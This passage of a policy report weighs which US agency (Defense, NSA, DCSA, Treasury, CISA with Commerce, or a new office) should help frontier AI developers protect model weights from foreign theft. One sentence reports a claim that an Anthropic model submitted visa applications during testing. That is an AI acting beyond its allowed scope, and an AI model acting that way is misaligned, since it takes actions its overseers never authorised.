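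Most of these difficulties came from the number and size of the companies and would not arise with frontier AI developers, which the department's own assessors could visit every year. The department has also acted on some of GAO's advice about measurement, which few SRMAs have done. It developed outcome measures for CMMC after GAO asked it to in 2021.

But CMMC would not normally protect the weights of a commercial model. It protects controlled unclassified information, which is information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company holds on the government's behalf. The definition excludes what a company creates for itself and keeps on its own systems. A developer could therefore pass the hardest level of CMMC and still have its weights stolen from a network that the assessors had no reason to inspect.

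### AI security in the 2026 defense act

Congress began to close this gap in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department buys and to make contractors follow it.

The section names model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build a system. The framework must cover theft, tampering, corrupted supply chains and insiders. It must give priority to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers would most want. Its strictest requirements must give these systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks that handle intelligence and military command. The Secretary must weigh these requirements against how much they could slow AI development.

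The wording may reach further than an ordinary contract clause. It covers every component involved in developing and running a system that the department acquires, so it could apply to the original weights on the developer's own network as well as to the military's copy. But it does not cover models that the department has not acquired, so a developer's newest and most valuable model could stay outside the framework for as long as the developer kept it for internal use.

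Contracts also bind only the companies that choose to sign them. Mitch and colleagues proposed making security a condition of federal sales, but warned that very strict requirements could discourage developers from taking part.

The section sets no deadline for the framework. The department only had to send Congress an update by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), which noted that CMMC also began as a provision in a defense act and took years to finish. Congress wanted the department to build the framework onto existing programs, including CMMC, as far as possible. Seven months later the department suspended CMMC's move to independent checks. Unless it restores those checks or writes separate ones for AI, developers might have to assess their own defenses against foreign intelligence services.

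### What the NSA offers

NSA staff break into the well-defended networks of foreign governments, stay hidden and copy files, as a foreign government would do to an AI developer. They therefore know from practice which defenses slow an intruder down. The agency's intercepts may also reveal what a foreign service is looking for before that service tries to get in. None of the civilian candidates has comparable experience.

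Part of the agency works openly with companies. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center serves any company that has a defense contract or access to the department's non-public information. NSA lists four services:

- A filter that blocks connections to malicious internet addresses.
- Scans that show a company what an attacker would see from outside.
- Threat intelligence.
- Automated attacks on the company's internal network to find its weaknesses.

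An NSA (2024) leaflet offered all four for free. Most would be of little use to a frontier developer, as would the assessments CISA used to provide. The intelligence would be useful, because no company can buy what the NSA learns inside foreign networks.

The Collaboration Center also houses the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023. Breaking Defense reported that General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, said the country must stop foreign actors from stealing its AI capabilities, so AI theft was one of the center's concerns from the start. The agency has since renamed the center, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the center's remit as AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base.

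The center's publications deal mostly with other problems. Its first guidance, which NSA (2024) announced in April 2024, was for organizations that run AI systems built by others. In May 2025 it issued advice on securing the data used to train and operate AI, together with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2025) described three risks: data from a supplier may be unreliable, an attacker may alter data on purpose, and the data a system processes in use may drift away from the data it was trained on. The guidance recommends digital signatures to confirm that changes to the data are genuine, records of where the data came from, and trusted computing infrastructure.

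A third document, from March 2026, covers the AI supply chain, including models, hardware and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. Frontier developers probably know much of what these documents contain.

The public guidance may understate what the center can do, since the NSA has good reason not to publish its best advice on stopping a foreign intelligence service. But its budget and staff numbers are also secret. If it became the lead agency, the public could not tell whether it had assigned 10 or 200 people to AI developers.

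### Vetting people and sites

An employee with access to model weights may be able to copy them more easily than a hacker could, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) specializes in insider threats. It does background investigations for most of the federal government and oversees security at roughly 10,000 companies that do classified work. Its inspectors check buildings, computer systems and foreign ownership, and its counterintelligence staff collect companies' reports of suspicious approaches. Companies have a strong incentive to follow DCSA's advice because they would lose their classified contracts if they lost their clearance.

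DCSA's authority has much the same limit as CMMC because it is tied to the government's secrets. The weights of a model that a company trained for public sale are not classified, and a developer cannot simply send DCSA a list of researchers to investigate. Mitch and colleagues suggested giving AI developers more access to government vetting programs. That would be useful, and DCSA could provide it without becoming the lead agency, a role for which it has no obvious AI expertise.

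Foreign staff are the most difficult part of any vetting plan. Security clearances are generally open only to US citizens. If a defense lead agency required a clearance to work with model weights, some of the foreign researchers it shut out might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad. Investigators would also struggle to check the background of someone who had lived mostly in China or Iran.

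A developer could avoid some of this by limiting who can copy the weights. Most researchers need to run and modify a model, but not to take a copy away. The developer could require clearances for the few administrators who control storage and let everyone else work through systems that block copying. Clearances still wouldn't guarantee against theft, since Edward Snowden had one when he copied the NSA's files in 2013.

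### Soldiers and spies at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the military from enforcing civilian law without permission from Congress. The law would not prevent the NSA from advising a company that wanted help, as it already does with defense contractors. It could become an obstacle if the lead agency also had to investigate and punish developers, so Congress would need to grant those powers clearly.

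The privacy objection is more serious for AI developers than for other companies. The NSA exists to collect foreign intelligence, and a developer's network carries the private conversations of many millions of Americans. When the NSA helps a company with security, it can also gain data. Its web filter processes 70 million lookups a day, which the agency analyzes to learn how foreign states are targeting contractors. At a parts supplier, the lookups show which sites employees and machines are trying to reach. At an AI developer, they might also show what AI agents look up for customers, unless the company kept the filter off the systems that serve the public.

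At least one frontier developer, Google, has a particular reason to be wary of the NSA. Documents that Snowden leaked indicated that the NSA had secretly tapped the links between Google's data centers overseas. If the NSA were the lead agency, Google would have to describe the weak points of its network to it.

The NSA's two missions can also conflict. When it finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret to use for spying. A flaw in data center equipment that both American and Chinese AI companies use would force it to choose between protecting the American companies and spying on the Chinese ones. Keeping flaws secret is also risky. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using a hacking tool leaked from the NSA.

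### The dispute with Anthropic

These older grievances probably matter less to developers than the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in February over this dispute.

The Defense Department was relying on Anthropic's models at the time. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a Washington Post report of March 4 that Anthropic's Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. It would be odd for the department to use Claude for that work if Claude endangered military systems. There was also no suggestion that Anthropic had protected its model weights poorly.

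Other developers could reasonably conclude that the department will use a security power to win a dispute over contract terms. If it were also their lead agency, it would hold their reports of break-ins and lists of their weaknesses. Separating the advisers from the contract negotiators would help only a little, because the Secretary is in charge of both, as well as the NSA and DCSA.

The dispute also shows a flaw in tying protection to defense contracts. A developer that lost its defense business could lose access to the NSA's services, and section 1513 would no longer require it to protect its weights.

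Developers on good terms with the Defense Department might welcome a closer relationship. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But a foreign state needs to steal the weights of only one leading model, so there would be a serious gap if even one developer avoided the lead agency. A civilian lead agency could also have disputes with developers, as Commerce's treatment of Anthropic in June showed.

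### Leading and advising

The case for a defense lead rests largely on the somewhat exaggerated claim that only the Defense Department and the NSA understand the attackers. The FBI investigates foreign spies inside the United States, CISA has helped companies remove Chinese hackers from their networks, and Google and Microsoft have large teams that track state hackers. But the NSA can watch those hackers from inside foreign networks, and the others mostly depend on it for what it learns there.

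A lead agency would need that knowledge to warn a developer that a particular intelligence service was trying to steal its model weights, to run a realistic simulated attack, and to judge whether a security plan would stop a foreign state. It could do the rest of its work without it, including keeping in touch with companies, running a council, taking calls at night, and checking whether a developer had fixed last year's problems.

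The NSA can do the first group of tasks as an adviser. It already does several of them for defense contractors, although the SRMA for their sector is the Defense Department as a whole. Mitch and colleagues likewise describe a system run from the Commerce Department in which NSA teams would attack developers' defenses.

Having the NSA advise another lead agency also has weaknesses. Without a formal duty to AI developers, the NSA may put their requests behind those of the military. Warnings also take longer when they pass through another agency, and GAO found in 2023 that limits on sharing classified information were a common problem even for existing SRMAs. Some of the developers' staff would need clearances so that the NSA could brief them directly. The lead agency would also need its own experts to know what to ask the NSA for and whether a developer had acted on the answer.

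A defense agency would make more sense as lead if the government decided to treat the most powerful models as military assets and keep them on isolated networks that only cleared staff could use. The Defense Department already has the rules, inspectors and secure sites for that. For models that companies sell to the public, the NSA could provide most of its help without being the lead agency, but it would need a clear instruction to help developers whether or not they had a defense contract.

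## Sharing the role among agencies or creating a new office

Each candidate could help a frontier AI developer with part of its security, but none could cover all of it. Since July 2025 the White House has divided work on AI security among several agencies but has not named any of them the lead for developers.

### Who is in charge of what

| Date | Arrangement | In charge | Treasury's part |
|---|---|---|---|
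| July 2025 | Center for sharing information on AI threats | DHS | None |
| June 2026 | Early government access to frontier models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly | Helps to design it |
| July 2026 | Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Manages it |
| September and October 2026 | White House Accord and AI task force | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary sits on the task force |
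| December 2026 | Deadlines for safety teams and outside auditors | The companies, under dates agreed with the task force | None reported |

The earliest of these arrangements comes from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which called on DHS to set up the information-sharing center with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director. Seven months later, CISA still had no completion date for the center. The plan also called on the Defense Department, DHS, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help leading AI developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. This is very close to a lead agency's job, but the plan gave it to all of these agencies.

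The June 2026 executive order gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the system for early access. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Commerce, whose staff had been testing AI developers' models for two years, only has to be consulted. The White House listed protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries among the order's aims, but no section assigns anyone to help developers protect theirs. The order does tell the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that instruction would not cover a spy who copied model weights with ordinary hacking tools.

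Early access is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) saw "mandatory implications" in the order. Ten days after the order, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic, which gave other developers a good reason to offer early access.

The same order created the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on July 14, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws, checks them and helps get the most urgent ones fixed. The White House (2026) credited Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department with setting it up, and CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that Treasury would manage it. Officials said it would use frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find flaws. AI developers therefore take part mainly by supplying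 tools, although fixing a flaw in software they use also removes one way for attackers to reach their model weights.

The White House Accord followed on September 29. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it, making voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though other companies' frontier models run in their data centers.

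Five days later President Trump announced the task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force's own report is due around February 2027 and would be an obvious place to name a lead agency for AI developers.

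In December the six companies agreed to deadlines for keeping their promises, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan 2026). By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments do not mention model weights, so an auditor could do everything they require without checking whether a spy could steal the weights.

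### Why Treasury matters

Treasury was an unlikely choice for so much of this work. As the SRMA for finance, it has struggled to get cyber risk data from its own sector. Nothing in the orders explains why it leads on software flaws, but it already works with banks, which are obvious targets for AI-assisted hackers. Johnson noted that Treasury and Commerce have had more prominent roles in AI policy under Trump.

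Treasury has been fairly quick. Gold Eagle started 42 days after the order, which was 12 days late but much faster than CISA's information-sharing center. The comparison makes Treasury look slightly better than it should, because Gold Eagle had a deadline and the personal backing of several cabinet members.

Treasury also has two powers relevant to the theft of model weights. It chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, so it could help block an investor from buying a stake in a developer. It can also impose sanctions on foreign companies that profit from stolen trade secrets. Neither power would help a developer find a spy in its network. Managing Gold Eagle gives Treasury no new control over developers, because Gold Eagle runs on existing authorities. Treasury would be a useful partner for a lead agency, but it has little public record of protecting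 AI models.

### A developer that suspects a theft

Suppose a security engineer at a frontier developer notices that someone used an administrator's account to copy a new model's weights, a little at a time, over several weeks. The methods resemble those of a foreign intelligence service, but the company is not certain.

An AI company might not have to tell any federal agency that a spy had copied its model. As of September 2026, CISA had not finished the rule on reporting cyber incidents. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force had told AI companies to report and fix "rogue behavior" by their products, after the State Department said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. That demand would not cover the theft, because a model that has been copied has not gone rogue.

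Other reporting duties depend on the company and the damage. A defense contractor must report a break-in within 72 hours if it affects certain defense information, but the weights of a commercial model may not count as such information. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, with an exception for national security. California's 2025 frontier AI law, as passed, requires developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft results in death or injury.

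A developer whose model weights are stolen may report the theft to any agency it chooses, and its lawyers would probably suggest the FBI. The FBI can investigate foreign spies and hackers inside the United States, and the Justice Department can prosecute economic espionage. The NSA can search foreign networks for the thieves and perhaps for the weights. But even a successful investigation could not undo the theft, because whoever has the weights can make more copies.

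The developer could ask CISA for technical help, which according to GAO must respond to requests from infrastructure owners as needed. A developer could probably make such a request as an information technology company. The NSA could also help if the developer had a defense contract. The developer would probably hire a private firm first, because the firm could have specialists at work within hours and the developer could control who saw the results.

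Nobody has general power to order the developer to improve its security afterward. CISA, the FBI and Treasury could recommend changes. The Defense Department could demand them through a contract, and Commerce could restrict exports of the model, but that would not fix the developer's network. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, can act against a company that misleads customers about its security. But it would have to show that the company had broken consumer protection law, and such cases often take years. A request from the task force would probably work faster, but it would depend on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the White House.

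Under a 2016 presidential directive on cyberattacks, the FBI investigates, DHS helps the victim, and the Director of National Intelligence's office coordinates intelligence. The directive relies on the sector's own agency to work out what the attack means for the business and its customers. If a model were stolen from an AI developer, that agency would be CISA, if anyone, and it would need to know how capable the model was and what a foreign state could do with it. CAISI is more likely to know this, but it has no assigned part in the response.

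### Sectors with more than one lead

Three existing sectors have agencies that share the SRMA role, and they give some idea of how joint leadership might work for AI.

In food and agriculture, the Agriculture Department and the Department of Health and Human Services divide the industry along an old legal boundary. The Agriculture Department inspects meat, while the Food and Drug Administration, part of Health and Human Services, covers most other foods. The boundary can be arbitrary. For example, the Agriculture Department generally oversees frozen pepperoni pizza, while the Food and Drug Administration generally oversees frozen cheese pizza. But a company can usually find out which agency to call.

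The government facilities sector lacks such a clear division. The Federal Protective Service, part of DHS, guards many of the buildings that the General Services Administration manages, so the two agencies often deal with the same places. But they gave GAO conflicting answers about whether voluntary participation made their work harder, so GAO left the sector out of its count of sectors with that problem. Disagreement between co-leads can therefore keep a sector out of the figures Congress sees.

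In the transportation sector, the Coast Guard shares DHS's part of the role but sent GAO no answers of its own. The Department of Transportation, the other co-lead, said that it had no plans at the time to request dedicated staff or money and would decide how to carry out its new duties once CISA issued guidance. When GAO later asked about ransomware, TSA had assessed the risk but the Department of Transportation had not. An outsider would struggle to tell whether that was neglect or a sensible division of labor.

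Sharing a sector does not always produce worse work. Government facilities, a shared sector, had the weakest of the 17 AI risk assessments, but transportation and food, which are also shared, did about as well as most sectors with a single lead. Problems seem to arise when two agencies have overlapping duties and no rule for settling disagreements.

### Why space is still not a sector

The effort to make space a critical infrastructure sector failed before any agencies began sharing the lead role. Satellites carry communications, guide ships and aircraft, and support the military, so several departments had a reasonable claim to lead the sector. The Defense Department runs GPS, Transportation licenses commercial launches, Commerce licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth, and DHS leads the communications sector.

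Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, took part in those arguments and told Johnson that getting space its own sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner". He said the documents were very difficult to finish because everyone in the government had to agree on the primary agency. His account fits the official reason, which was that space was already part of too many sectors. When an industry is spread across many sectors, many agencies have something to lose.

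Hayden's account is plausible, though it comes from one participant whose former department had a stake in the outcome. Supporters of a designation have to win over every department, so a department that objects to another's leadership can stall it by delaying. It loses nothing by doing so, since it keeps its existing powers.

The same could happen with AI, as Hayden expects. The June order gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA each an interest to protect, and Commerce already has its testing agreements.

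But a president who cares enough can end such a dispute. Trump gave the software clearinghouse to Treasury in a single paragraph of an order, even though CISA had done similar work for years. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to designate an AI sector partly so that the government will have to identify a lead agency. The history of space suggests that the White House should instead choose the lead agency before it asks departments to approve a new sector.

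### Appointing co-leads

CISA and Commerce would be the most natural pair. CISA knows how to help a company remove foreign hackers from its network, and Commerce's CAISI knows the models and the people who build them. The best argument for making them co-leads is that both would have a formal duty to the developers and would have to answer to Congress for neglecting it, whereas an agency that only advises can put the work aside when it gets busy.

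However, the agencies could agree that CISA covers networks and buildings while CAISI covers models, and that division would still fail in the most important case, when a spy enters through a developer's network and steals a model. The developer might then have to brief both agencies and reconcile their advice while trying to remove the intruder. Energy Department officials warned GAO that unclear roles among SRMAs could confuse companies. They were talking about agencies that lead different sectors, and the confusion could be worse when two agencies share one.

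A written agreement would reduce the problem if it specified who takes the first call and who decides when the agencies disagree. But an agency with both powers would in effect be the lead, and the other would be its adviser.

### One coordinator with specialists elsewhere

Under this option, one agency would deal with the developers and assign technical work to others. The NSA would supply intelligence and simulated attacks, CAISI would judge how dangerous a stolen model is, and the FBI would investigate. The coordinating agency could be fairly small, since it would serve only about five companies.

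The government has tried a similar division of work for testing. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM–25* (2024) made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the main contact for developers that volunteered their models for testing. The NSA was to test classified cyber risks, and the Energy Department was to test nuclear ones. Developers cooperated, but the memorandum cannot explain all of that cooperation because some of it had begun earlier.

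A coordinator would appeal to a developer because the developer would have one office to contact and one group of people to trust. It would not have to know which agency had the right expertise or repeat its account to each one. The coordinator could also keep the developer's reports from officials who negotiate contracts or enforce export controls, provided that the coordinator was not in the same department as those officials.

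The main objection is that all the specialists, not only the NSA's, would work for agencies other than the coordinator and could put other tasks first. CISA's record as a coordinator is discouraging, since its officials admitted in 2022 that the council of infrastructure agencies it chairs had been relatively inactive. The coordinator would need signed commitments from the specialist agencies on staff numbers and response times.

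The arrangement could also change with the president. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 replaced Biden's NSM-25 about 20 months after Biden signed it. A developer might spend that long building a relationship with its coordinator and then have to start again. Only a statute would offer much protection against this.

### A new office

The best reason to create a new office is that it could hire people who understand both AI and foreign intelligence services, a combination that no existing candidate clearly has. It could also start without the other candidates' conflicts of interest. Developers would have less to fear from reporting a break-in to an office that doesn't grant export licenses, buy AI products or promote an industry.

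A new office would not need to be large, because unlike RAND's proposed institute it would only advise companies. Fifty people at $250,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's whole budget, not counting computers or secure buildings.

The strongest argument against a new office is the time it would take to set up. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021, but the office received no dedicated funding until that November. An AI security office would also have to recruit scarce experts and then wait for their security clearances, and foreign states could try to steal model weights throughout that period.

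The new office would also take scarce staff from CAISI and the NSA and add another agency competing to lead. A small office without a powerful cabinet secretary behind it might lose that competition even if Congress had formally put it in charge.

Congress could save time by building the office around people the government already employs. It created CISA in 2018 by renaming and reorganizing an existing part of DHS. Moving CAISI's staff into a new office would also bring their contacts with developers. The office would still need to borrow or hire specialists in physical security, insider threats and counterintelligence before it could advise a developer on guarding its weights.
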